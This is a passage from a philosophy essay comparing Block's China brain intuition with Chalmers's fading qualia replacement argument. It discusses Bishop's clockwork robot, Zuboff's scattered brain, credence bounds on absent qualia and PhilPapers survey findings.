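Size is a weak reason to stop the replacement series before it reaches the China brain, since Block's robot, with its homunculi inside an ordinary head, provokes the same intuition as the crowd. Distance is a more plausible reason, but it also seems weak, because a neuron ten miles from its neighbours would behave just as it does in place if its signals arrived reliably and on time. Block sees nothing absurd in a radio link between a person's brain and body, and it is hard to see why a radio link between two parts of the brain would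 be more absurd. *Minds and Material Composition* places his crowd in a tradition of stories that make things other than brains mimic brains by "flatly ignoring" what may be hard technological limits. It also asks whether the experience belongs to the neurons that take part in a pattern of activity, considered simply as a collection. If it does, nothing in the description of the pattern obviously requires those neurons to touch.

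The limits do affect timing. A radio signal covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. Scattering someone's neurons across a city would hardly delay their signals, but a signal crossing 5,000 kilometres of China would take about 17 thousandths of a second, much longer than a signal usually takes to pass from one neuron to the next. If the brain's state needs updating a thousand times a second, and a person takes one second to update one neuron, a billion citizens with 86 neurons each would need about a day to produce one second of the basketball game. The single operator would need about 2.7 million years.

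Slowness is a problem for the replacement series but not for the finished crowd. Halfway along, billions of people have to respond to neurons that fire within thousandths of a second. Ordinary people would respond far too late to keep the remaining neurons firing in their normal pattern, so these middle cases would not be functional isomorphs. Chalmers can make the homunculi superhumanly fast, or he can slow the brain before anyone replaces a neuron. If every process in a man's brain ran at half speed, then at a quarter, and so on, and the signals from his senses slowed to match, he would make the same judgments in the same order, only later. If his experience faded as he slowed down, he would be wrong about it in the way that Joe is.

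A critic could still stop here by holding that experience requires the brain to integrate information within a fixed amount of clock time, such as half a second. This view is coherent, but the slowed man's reports could not support it, since he would say that everything seemed normal. The critic would also have to explain why clock time matters when the order and relative timing of everything in the brain stay the same. On this view, a very slow brain of ordinary neurons would feel nothing either, so the China brain would lack experience because it is slow, not because it is made of people.

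### Parts with minds of their own

The most striking difference between the crowd and the brain is that the crowd's parts are themselves conscious. Putnam's rule against conscious parts was meant to exclude systems like the crowd, and *Troubles with Functionalism* looks for a version that works. If the rule excludes only creatures *all* of whose parts have the organization of sentient beings, it allows the homunculi-headed robot, because the robot has a mechanical body as well as its little men. If it excludes creatures with *any* such part, it implies that pregnant women and people with sentient parasites cannot feel pain. Block therefore tries a rule that no conscious part may play a crucial role in giving the whole its functional organization, which excludes the robot but not the pregnant woman.

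His counterexample, published seventeen years before Chalmers's argument, is a gradual replacement. He imagines a distant part of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible and some of the people are much smaller than our elementary particles. They discover our kind of matter and decide to imitate it. They build vast numbers of spaceships about the sizes of electrons, protons and the other particles, and fly them the way those particles behave. Each ship carries experts on our particles and a generator for the radiation the particles give off. Together the ships make up substances with the physical and chemical characteristics of oxygen, carbon and the other elements.

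You arrive in this region and, knowing none of this, set up a colony where you grow food from the imitation elements and breathe the imitation air. Because your body constantly exchanges molecules with its surroundings, after a few years you consist mainly of tiny people in ships. Block argues that you would be no less able to think or feel pain. He writes that changes that leave the electrochemical workings of the synapses alone do not, as far as anyone knows, affect how the brain operates, and do not affect mentality.

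This case removes a natural explanation of the China-brain intuition, that the crowd seems unfeeling because it already contains too much mental life. The crews of the ships can also be bored or excited, yet you would breathe and feel as usual as long as they kept the ships behaving like oxygen. Block concludes that what matters is how the minds of the parts contribute to the working of the whole.

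In the spaceship case, the tiny creatures affect only your microphysics, so no test in human psychology or neurophysiology would find anything different about you. The homunculi in the robot's head do the work of neurons, but theories of how neurons operate do not apply to them. This fits Block's suggestion that our verdicts depend partly on how far a system differs from us in its psychology and neurophysiology.

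We can fill the gap between Block's two cases with a series of our own. At first, each ship imitates one particle. In later stages, a single ship imitates a whole molecule, then an ion channel in a neuron's membrane, then a synapse, and finally an entire neuron. At every stage, the ships affect everything outside them as the missing parts would have, but they replace more and more of the brain's physiology. On Block's reasoning, the early stages don't change your experience. The last stage is the crowd of homunculi. His remark about synapses suggests that this reasoning stops applying around the point where ships start to replace electrochemical mechanisms.

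That is a principled place to stop, but not because of the crew, since a chip that imitated a synapse would remove the same mechanisms as a ship that did. Someone who stops the series here thinks that experience depends on the biology of neurons, and so has to answer the case of Joe like any other biological theorist. Someone who thinks a silicon brain could feel pain but a crowd could not has a harder task, because they have already accepted that chips can replace the biology, and size, distance and conscious parts give them no other place to stop. Perhaps speed does, if they are willing to deny that slow brains feel. Mogensen's reply helps the biological theorist with the replacement of neurons, since it can become indeterminate whether a half-replaced organ is a brain, but it does not help against doubling up, where no neurons remain.

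### Bishop's clockwork robot

If small steps can carry experience from a brain to a stack of paper, they might also carry it to things that no functionalist would call conscious. In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Mark Bishop tries to show that they do, starting from an argument of Putnam's about what it takes to run a program.

His example is a machine of Alan Turing's, a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn each second unless someone puts on a brake, and that lights a lamp in one of its three positions. If the brake stays off for six seconds, the wheel passes through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 3. In the same time, a counter like the mileage counter in a car could pass through states 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Suppose we call the counter's states 1 and 4 "position 1", its states 2 and 5 "position 2" and its states 3 and 6 "position 3". Under these labels, the counter goes through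 the same sequence as the wheel. Putnam argued that almost any physical object, such as a rock, passes through enough different states to be labelled this way. If going through the right sequence of states were enough for experience, almost any physical object would have experiences.

Chalmers replies that the counter copies only one run. If someone had put on the brake, the wheel would have stopped and the counter would have carried on. The wheel's organization includes what it would do with or without the brake, so the counter does not realize it. Flag-bearers reading from a script fail to realize the organization they are meant to copy for the same reason. Chalmers's definition of functional organization depends on counterfactuals, which are facts about what would have happened.

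Bishop then uses the fading qualia argument against this reply. He imagines a robot, R1, whose program copies the fine-grained organization of a conscious being, so Chalmers should agree that it has experiences. A red square stays in front of R1's camera, and R1 keeps reporting the colour. Engineers delete the program branches that R1 does not take with this input, one at a time, until R1 becomes R2, which can only run through one fixed sequence of states. If R1 sees vivid red and R2 sees nothing, the experience must stop being vivid somewhere between them. But neighbouring robots in the series differ only in a branch that neither uses. Bishop finds it implausible that an unused branch could affect what the robot experiences, and concludes that R1 and R2 have the same experience. Since any physical object could generate R2's states, Chalmers would have to attribute experience to rocks or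 give up functionalism.

According to Bishop, Chalmers objects that this series differs from his own because R1 responds to its input, while R2 merely acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop answers that losing this sensitivity cannot matter. If a fault froze the image in R1's memory as a red square, R1 would report red whatever was in front of the camera, and Bishop thinks its experience would clearly be unaffected.

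R1 loses much less when its image is frozen than R2 does. With a frozen image, R1 is like a person who can't move their eyes from a red wall. Its internal states still depend on one another, so if its memories were different, its next thought would be different too. R2 has lost all of these dependencies. For the same reason, the argument here lacks the step that makes Joe so puzzling. Joe is rational and has all his cognitive abilities, whereas a robot halfway between R1 and R2 has lost many of its abilities and would go wrong as soon as anything unexpected happened. Its capacity to judge its experience may decline along with the experience, much as it does when people fall asleep.

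Bishop can still point out that nothing unexpected happens during the run. *Counterfactual Computational Vehicles of Consciousness*, the abstract of a talk that argues against him, states his conclusion that a functionalist who says unused branches matter cannot be a physicalist, because two systems could then differ only in non-physical properties and yet have different experiences. The weak point is the assumption that counterfactual differences are non-physical. A glass that would break if dropped differs physically from one that wouldn't, even if nobody drops either. Likewise, R1 contains working parts that R2 lacks.

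It is still odd that these parts matter while idle, since Chalmers gives no weight to the idle backup circuit in the dancing qualia case. He can distinguish the cases because the backup would not affect the rest of his brain whatever he looked at, while an unused branch in R1 would have taken over if the square had been blue. But he has to accept that a part can contribute to an experience by being ready to act.

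The difficulty is sharper if the surgeons use a recording. Suppose they record every neuron in Chalmers's brain during one minute of the basketball game, then run the minute again from the same starting state with the same signals from his senses. During the rerun, they replace each neuron with a device that plays back what that neuron did the first time. Every device sends the right signals at the right moments, but none responds to anything. The corresponding change in the China brain is to give each citizen a script of the calls they made last time and tell them to ignore incoming calls, so that the crowd still makes all the same calls.

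Replacing one of Chalmers's neurons with a recording should make no noticeable difference to him. Replacing them all produces a system that his principle doesn't cover, because the playback is not a functional isomorph of his brain. If the playback feels nothing, experience must fade or stop somewhere in the series, although everyone in it says the same thing and the same signals pass through the same places. A defender of organizational invariance can say that judgment fades too, because a device that only replays a recording isn't judging anything. This reply is consistent and avoids Joe's error about his own experience, but it implies that a person could gradually stop thinking during a minute in which every signal in their head was the same as it would have been without the replacements.

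This kind of case is also a problem for biological theorists. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) ask whether recording the electrical pulses of all the neurons in a person's brain during a conscious experience, then playing them back into the same neurons, would bring back the experience. Someone who identifies experience with a pattern of neural activity has some reason to say yes, since the neurons and the pattern are both there. Chalmers's principle leaves the question open, because the recording now drives the neurons instead of the neurons driving one another.

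### Zuboff's scattered brain

Arnold Zuboff's 1981 short story *The Story of a Brain* takes the method of small steps even further. A young man's body is rotting, and his scientist friends keep his brain alive in a bath. A machine makes the neurons fire as they would if he were out enjoying himself. The scientists all accept what they call the neural theory of experience, which holds that the state of the nervous system determines what someone experiences.

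One night a drunken watchman falls against the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. The scientists consider connecting the separated neurons with tiny wires. One of them, Cassander, worries that the two halves may need to be close together to have a single experience. The others ask how using wires could matter, since the difference would not register in any structure responsible for speech or thought. They reject wires and radio only because the signals would arrive slightly late. Instead they fit each half with a cartridge that plays, at exactly the right moments, the signals the other half would have sent.

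The halves can now run without each other, so the scientists put them in different laboratories and later run them on different days, giving Cassander the same answer each time. A thousand years later, each neuron has its own bath and cartridge, and billions of people take pride in looking after one neuron each. The table lists what each change removes.

| Step in the story | What it removes | Do the separated parts still affect one another? |
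|---|---|---|
| Wires or radio join the halves | closeness | yes, slightly late |
| Cartridges play programmed signals | causal connection between the halves | no |
| The halves run on different days | simultaneity | no |
| Each neuron has its own cartridge | all remaining connections | no |
| One neuron of each type fires once | the pattern itself | no |

The last step occurs to a man called Spoilar when a neighbour whose bath has smashed asks to use his neuron. Spoilar reasons that if neurons of the same type are interchangeable and their positions don't matter, one neuron could fire in place of all the others of its type. If order doesn't matter either, a single firing of each type would be enough for all possible experiences, and such firings already occur in any ordinary head. But then having an experience is no evidence that there is a whole brain behind it, let alone a world of brains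 and laboratories. The theory has destroyed the evidence for the physiology that led people to accept it, and the project collapses. Spoilar sees that the only way out is to accept at least some of Cassander's conditions.

Zuboff's billions of operators resemble Block's population but are organized quite differently. Each of Block's citizens responds to signals from the others, whereas Zuboff's operators play their programs whatever happens in the next bath. A defender of organizational invariance can therefore accept the stages with wires and radio but agree with Cassander once the cartridges arrive, because one half of the brain then stops depending on the other. The crowd of homunculi on radios preserves this dependence, and so does the single operator with written records, since each new mark depends on the earlier ones.

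The defender does have to give up the scientists' favourite argument. The scientists ask how the halves could know about the change, and conclude from the lack of an answer that it makes no difference to experience. The defender cannot argue in the same way that the chips preserve experience because the surviving neurons still get their usual signals, since a surviving neuron would get its usual signals from a cartridge too. Chalmers's case for Joe instead depends on the whole system continuing to work as a rational mind that responds to whatever comes next, which a brain running on cartridges cannot do.

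## How to weigh the two intuitions against each other

Someone who follows a patient through the replacement series may conclude that a crowd organized like a brain would feel what the brain felt, while someone who starts with the crowd may be sure it feels nothing. Whether these beliefs contradict each other depends on how much the second person is claiming.

### How far the intuitions conflict

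"The China brain would feel nothing" can express beliefs of very different strength.

| Belief about the crowd | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| We can describe it as unfeeling without contradicting ourselves | analytic functionalism |
| It would feel nothing in some world with other laws of nature | any claim that organization guarantees experience in every possible world |
| If each citizen followed one line of a table of a person's overall states, it would feel nothing in our world | organizational invariance at that coarse grain |
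| If it matched a brain neuron for neuron, it would feel nothing in our world | organizational invariance at the grain of the replacement cases |

Only the last belief contradicts what the replacement arguments support. Chalmers accepts the first and does not dispute the second, so someone impressed by both thought experiments can agree with him that only the laws of our world connect experience to organization. That person must also accept that if a population were actually organized like a brain in pain, there would be a pain that no citizen felt.

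People who have the intuition may not know whether they believe only that an unfeeling crowd is conceivable or that a real crowd would feel nothing. One way to find out is to ask whether they would pay fifty dollars to stop someone from holding the hand of the running crowd's artificial body in a flame for an hour. The conceivability of an unfeeling crowd gives them no reason to refuse, since it is also conceivable that their neighbour feels nothing. If they would refuse with an easy mind, they have judged that the crowd in our world feels nothing.

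Many people who find the China brain absurd are probably making that judgment, and Block has a reason to make it too, because he suggests that qualia depend on physiology or chemistry.

### A verdict about a crowd and an inference about a patient

People who hear the China brain case find that they cannot believe the crowd has a headache, usually without inferring this from anything else. But the judgment about Joe rests on a generalization that rational people who are paying attention don't go badly wrong about vivid experiences.

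A direct verdict about a case is weak evidence if people would have reached it whether or not it was true. Suppose that crowds organized like brains do have experiences. We would still never have met one, we would still find the idea bizarre, and imagining the case would still tell us nothing about whether the crowd had a headache. So people would probably deny that crowds have experiences almost as often as they would if crowds felt nothing.

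Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 percent of people would find the idea of a crowd having feelings absurd if crowds felt nothing, and 85 percent would find it absurd even if crowds did have feelings. Someone who was 50 percent confident that crowds feel nothing, and then noticed that the idea seemed absurd to them, should become only about 53 percent confident. Further examples, such as water pipes, wind machines, or toilet paper and stones, would add little evidence, because the same habit of mind probably makes them all seem absurd.

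The feeling that Joe is incredible has the same weakness. We have only met people with ordinary brains, so we would find Joe incredible even if silicon did dim people's experience. But there is some evidence for the generalization behind the feeling, that people are usually right about the bright colours and bad headaches they attend to. If they were usually wrong, their reports would probably fit much less well with what they can tell apart, what they avoid and what they remember. This evidence comes only from people with neural brains, so whether it extends to Joe remains open, as Schwitzgebel and Block insist.

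A defender of the China-brain intuition could say that past observation supports it too, since every being we know to be conscious is an animal with a nervous system. But we have never observed a crowd organized like a brain, and if we did, we would not know how to test it for experience.

The replacement series begins with a person who is certainly conscious, so anyone who thinks the last system feels nothing has to explain how the experience was lost. Someone who considers the crowd on its own doesn't have to explain such a loss. The series is therefore better at exposing the difficulties of a view, but it doesn't show that Joe is conscious. As the replacement goes on, the patient becomes less like anyone we know to be conscious. By the last chip, the patient shares only their organization with the original person, and the two sides disagree about whether organization is enough for consciousness.

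Scale makes the intuition about the China brain in particular harder to trust. Schwitzgebel argues this about Searle's Chinese room, where people tend to picture a man working slowly through a thick book. A language model that can pass for human in a short conversation carries out hundreds of trillions of instructions, and he estimates that Searle would need tens of thousands of lifetimes to do the same by hand. If the man instead looked up a ready-made reply to every possible five-minute conversation, the book would need about 10^1000 pages. Schwitzgebel compares trusting our intuitions at this scale to using our sense of how thrown rocks move to judge how light behaves at the edge of a black hole. He concludes that we need an argument to show that the room wouldn't understand Chinese, not that it would.

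The China brain needs fewer people if each citizen stands in for several neurons, but it is still no easier to picture billions of people exchanging signals at once. Joe is also a strange case, though he is closer to what we know because he has a human body, a human way of thinking and half a human brain.

### What might explain each intuition away

Besides the crowd's size and its members' minds, the point of view people take when they imagine the China brain may mislead them. It is natural to picture being one citizen who receives a radio signal and passes it on. That citizen has no headache, so it is easy to conclude that the whole system has none either. But the citizen plays the role of a neuron, and we don't judge whether a person is in pain by imagining being one of their neurons.

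People are also quick to see a mind in a face or in lifelike movement, and the usual description of the China brain directs attention away from both. If you had talked and joked with the artificial body for a month before finding out about the radios, you might doubt that it had ever felt anything. But you would probably be less certain than someone who had heard about the radios first. If so, part of the certainty comes from the order in which people learn the facts.

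The same cues could explain why Joe seems so clearly conscious and so unlikely to be wrong. He has a familiar face and voice and an ordinary past, and each operation on him is tiny. When we imagine being him, we are also tempted to add an observer he does not have, one who remembers the old red and would be startled by the new pink. Joe's memory of red and his judgment about what he now sees depend on processes that have not changed, so imagining how startled we would be is a poor guide to what would happen to him.

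This explanation weakens the feeling that Joe is impossible. It weakens the argument less, because someone could accept the argument without imagining Joe's point of view, by expecting people to be right about their present experience. The China brain has no comparable argument to support it unless the critic adds a positive theory, such as Block's suggestion about physiology.

The two intuitions can also conflict over a single system. After Cuda's operations, Fred's head contains only homunculi signalling to one another, as the head of Block's robot does. The system seems likely to go on feeling pain when we think of it as Fred after his last operation, but not when we think of it as a robot full of little men. Some of this difference could come from the level of detail, since the robot's men follow lines of a table and Fred's replace neurons. But many people will still find the robot unfeeling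 if its men do the work of neurons. If the two systems then match in every present respect, one of the judgments must be wrong, unless their different pasts affect whether they feel pain.

Michael Tye thinks a system of homunculi has no experience, while a person whose neurons are replaced one by one with chips keeps theirs, and he infers that a system's history matters as well as its function. This view would let someone keep both intuitions. However, Chalmers points out that a fading case can vary a system's history, although the switch in the dancing case cannot. We could imagine a row of people who are in the same state now, starting with someone who has lived an ordinary life and ending with a duplicate assembled this morning, with each containing slightly more newly assembled material than the last. If the duplicate feels nothing, someone in the row has a faded experience and calls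 it vivid. Tye would have to accept that such a person is possible or explain why the row would not contain one.

### A ceiling on belief in absent qualia

Anyone who believes that absent qualia are possible in our world also has to believe something about the replacement series. If the last system has no experience, experience must have ended suddenly, faded without the person noticing, or passed through a stage in which there was no fact about whether it was present. These are the three outcomes left standing by the earlier objections, and the ordinary rules of probability then set a limit:

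credence in absent qualia ≤ credence in sudden loss + credence in unnoticed fading + credence in indeterminate loss.

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 100 percent. By the same rule, if a burglar could have entered only by the door, the window or the roof, your credence in a burglary can't exceed the sum of your credences in the three routes. The sum is an upper limit because the outcomes could overlap. For instance, experience might end suddenly if neurons were replaced in one order and fade if they were replaced in another.

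Suppose, using invented figures, that someone gives 2 percent to sudden loss of experience, 5 percent to unnoticed fading and 20 percent to indeterminate loss, for a total of 27 percent. Suppose also that, after thinking about the China brain, they are 60 percent confident that such a crowd would feel nothing in our world. These beliefs are inconsistent, because the person is 33 points more confident in the loss of experience than in all the ways it could happen combined. They could fix this in several ways.

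| Credence, in percent | At first | Keeping the China-brain verdict | Keeping the replacement verdicts | Splitting the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Unnoticed fading | 5 | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| Indeterminate loss | 20 | 45 | 20 | 30 |
| Sum of the three | 27 | 60 | 27 | 40 |
| Absent qualia | 60 | 60 | 27 | 40 |

The arithmetic shows only that a person can't consistently hold all the figures in the first column, so it doesn't favour any of the last three. To choose between those, they have to ask which of their original figures is better supported. The China-brain intuition is poor support for the 60 percent figure if people would have much the same intuition whether or not such a crowd could be conscious.

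Raising the other figures also has consequences. Mogensen's account of indeterminate loss requires that consciousness can have borderline cases, that conscious brain activity is holistic in his sense, and that experience is a kind of brain activity. Suppose someone gives the first claim 50 percent, and the second 50 percent if the first is true. They would then have to give the third 80 percent if both are true for the probability of all three to reach 20 percent. To reach 45 percent, they could raise these three figures to 80, 75 and 75. That is a lot of confidence in two disputed claims about the mind and a biological theory, and the China brain gives no direct support to the first two claims.

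Critics have done most to change the figure for unnoticed fading. If someone thinks Schwitzgebel and Block have shown that we have no good reason to trust Joe's reports, 5 percent is too low. If they raise it to 30 percent and leave the other two figures alone, the ceiling rises to 52 percent, and they need to give up only 8 points of their original 60. This figure therefore largely determines how much the replacement argument should change anyone's mind about the crowd.

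A person has to set the probability of unnoticed fading without first deciding whether silicon can feel, or the reasoning is circular. Someone who sets it at 5 percent because they already believe that Robot is conscious will get a low ceiling, but only because they assumed the conclusion. The figure should reflect how surprising it would be for a rational, attentive person to be as wrong as Joe, allowing for the possibility that this person's brain is unlike any we have studied.

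The list of outcomes could also be incomplete. Searle's trapped patient notices their experience disappearing but cannot say so, and anyone who rejects Chalmers's reply to that case has to add a fourth term. Someone may also think that a conscious person could have an isomorph that no series of small replacements connects to them. If they give 10 percent to absent qualia in such an isomorph, the original ceiling rises from 27 to 37 percent.

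The limit on confidence is much lower for someone who accepts that silicon would preserve experience but denies that the crowd has any. They must hold that experience is lost when people replace the chips, after the neurons have gone, and Mogensen's account doesn't help there. Without some other source of indeterminacy, the loss must be either sudden or an unnoticed fading, so on the original figures their confidence that the crowd feels nothing could not exceed 7 percent.

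### Where the main authors stand

The philosophers who have written most directly about both kinds of case differ mainly in which of these outcomes they find credible.

| Author | How experience might be lost in the series | A crowd organized like a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | no plausible way | would have experience |
| Cuda | no way that a physicalist can accept | a physicalist should say that it would |
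| Searle | perhaps while the patient notices, unable to say so | its organization alone is not enough |
| Block | fading that the patient fails to notice | probably has no qualia |
| Mogensen | indeterminately | leaves the question open |
| Schwitzgebel | fading that the patient fails to notice | distrusts intuitions about such cases |

Chalmers and Cuda agree about the crowd but differ over Joe. Cuda thinks Joe's case makes no sense, so he would put the probability of unnoticed fading at zero. Chalmers puts it very low but not at zero, and claims only that for his opponents "the cost is higher than one might have expected."

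In 1978 Block doubted that the homunculi-head had experience, but a good theory could have removed that doubt. More recently he has said that it has no experience because it lacks the biological mechanisms that experience depends on. He has also denied that we have any conception of how to find out that such a system is conscious. These two remarks are compatible if he thinks we can have a theoretical reason to deny that the homunculi-head has experience, but could never have evidence that settled that it does. Whether or not he thinks this, his verdict now depends much more on his views about biology than on the China brain thought experiment.

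Searle would presumably object to the ceiling, because his trapped patient is an outcome that it leaves out.

Mogensen calls the fading qualia argument perhaps the strongest support for the view that consciousness does not depend on what a system is made of. He opens his paper by asking whether it is really plausible that a group of people with walkie-talkies could together be conscious, which suggests he doubts it. But he claims only that Chalmers has not given a convincing argument for organizational invariance. A reader who accepts his reply is back at the stand-off Chalmers wanted to break, with a direct intuition that the crowd is not conscious and no decisive argument that it is.

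### The Copernican argument

Schwitzgebel rejects Chalmers's fading qualia argument but still thinks that consciousness does not require neurons like ours. In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), he considers three arguments for this view and accepts one. He also rejects the argument that consciousness best explains sophisticated behaviour, because people do many complicated things without consciousness, such as keeping their balance while they walk.

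Schwitzgebel keeps the argument about life on other planets that he developed with Jeremy Pober. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies and at least 10^21 stars, so even if complex life is extremely rare, it has probably evolved elsewhere. He asks us to imagine at least a thousand species, scattered across space and time, that make long-term plans, use language with a grammar and cooperate on projects that take years. Humans could be the only conscious species among them, but that would make us special, much as living at the exact centre of the universe would. He thinks we should assume we are not special unless we have evidence that we are.

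Schwitzgebel imagines a visiting species with a consciousness detector. If the visitors found no consciousness in one sophisticated species after another, then detected it in humans, they would conclude that something extraordinary was going on here. He thinks we should not expect to be extraordinary in that way. Many of the other species are probably conscious, and they are unlikely to share our neurobiology in every detail, so consciousness can't depend on those details.

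This avoids both weak points that the critics found in the replacement arguments, because it doesn't need a working copy of a neuron or depend on anyone's judgments about their own fading experience.

It has its own weak point, which is that we did not choose our species at random. Suppose there are a thousand sophisticated species, and compare the hypothesis that all of them are conscious with the hypothesis that only one is. If the visitors picked a species at random and got a positive reading, this would favour the first hypothesis by a thousand to one, because the reading would be certain if all were conscious and would have a one-in-a-thousand chance if only one were. But we started with ourselves, and anyone who starts with their own experience will find a conscious species whether there is one or a thousand. On this reasoning, we can't infer from our own case how many other species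 are conscious.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason from the fact that one exists. On some accounts, you are more likely to exist if there are more conscious beings, which restores the advantage. Schwitzgebel could also rely less on the surprise and more on the lack of any reason to think that our materials are special. That consideration is more modest, but it does not depend on how we came to be in the sample, and someone unconvinced by the replacement arguments can still use it.

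Even if the argument succeeds, it supports a weaker claim than organizational invariance. It concerns species with sophisticated behavior, whatever their internal organization, and it leaves open whether they feel anything like what we feel. Schwitzgebel adds that it does not show that silicon chips can support consciousness, because evolution may everywhere produce biological systems with some feature that chips lack.

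It is also doubtful how much the argument helps the China brain. The aliens in the argument developed their abilities by dealing with their own surroundings, while Block's crowd copies a human being. Schwitzgebel warns against taking the behaviour of mimics at face value, as Block warned about the robot's winces. A harmless snake may shake its tail in dry leaves like a rattlesnake, and once we know why it does this, the noise is no longer evidence of venom.

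This applies most clearly to a crowd that follows a list of the right responses. A crowd that copies a brain neuron for neuron reproduces the process that makes us wince, not just the wince, so the comparison with the snake is less apt. But the Copernican argument gives no positive reason to think this crowd is conscious. It can make someone less confident that only neurons can produce consciousness, and so lower a credence in absent qualia that rested on a narrow biological theory. If their 60 percent came from the strangeness of a crowd, the argument barely lowers it.

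### What surveys show

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey is the best available evidence of how philosophers divide on these questions. David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers from around the world, and 1,785 completed the survey. Everyone answered the main questions. The organizers assigned each additional question, including those on theories of consciousness and mind uploading, to a random sixth of the respondents. Others could choose to answer it, so some of the people who did were volunteers.

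Functionalism about consciousness was the most popular of the listed theories, with about a third accepting or leaning towards it, followed by dualism with a little over a fifth. These figures do not measure how many philosophers accept organizational invariance. Chalmers accepts it and would count as a dualist, and someone can call themselves a functionalist while thinking only a living brain has the right functions.

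Another question asked about zombies, which are exact physical duplicates of us that have no experience. About 37 percent thought them conceivable but not possible, 24 percent thought them metaphysically possible and 16 percent thought them inconceivable. So the people who gave the most common answer distinguished what we can conceive from what could exist. Someone needs that distinction to grant that an unfeeling crowd is conceivable without believing that one could exist. But zombies share our material as well as our organization, so we can't infer from these answers what respondents think about silicon or crowds.

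The question closest to neuron replacement in PhilPeople's *Survey questions* was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" A little over half of those who answered chose death, and a little over a quarter chose survival. Someone could accept Chalmers's conclusion and still choose death, because the question is about whether the person survives, and they might think that the emulation would be fully conscious but somebody else. The answers to a question about a teletransporter, which rebuilds a person from new matter, suggest that many philosophers do think this way. About 40 percent chose death and 35 percent chose survival, even though the rebuilt person would have an ordinary human brain.

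Philosophers were less willing to accept survival for the emulation than for the teletransporter, so the change to digital hardware may trouble some of them. However, the two groups of respondents were not the same, and they were not asked for their reasons. Those who chose survival presumably think the emulation would be conscious, which suggests that at least a quarter of respondents, and possibly many more, think so. The question also doesn't specify whether the replacement is gradual, which Chalmers's argument depends on.

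There is even less evidence about people outside philosophy. Several psychological studies have surveyed the public about mind uploading, but mainly about whether it is morally acceptable. They found, for example, that people who know more science fiction approve of it more and religious Americans approve of it less. These findings don't show whether people think an uploaded mind would feel anything.

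Surveys have found some reluctance to attribute feelings to companies and groups, but no published study seems to have described a gradual replacement like Joe's to lay people and asked what the patient would experience halfway through. Researchers could easily run such a study. They could describe the same final system to one group as a patient after many small operations and to another as a newly built network of people, then ask both groups whether it could be in pain. If the answers differed widely, they would support the suspicion that much of the strength of both intuitions comes from how philosophers tell the stories.
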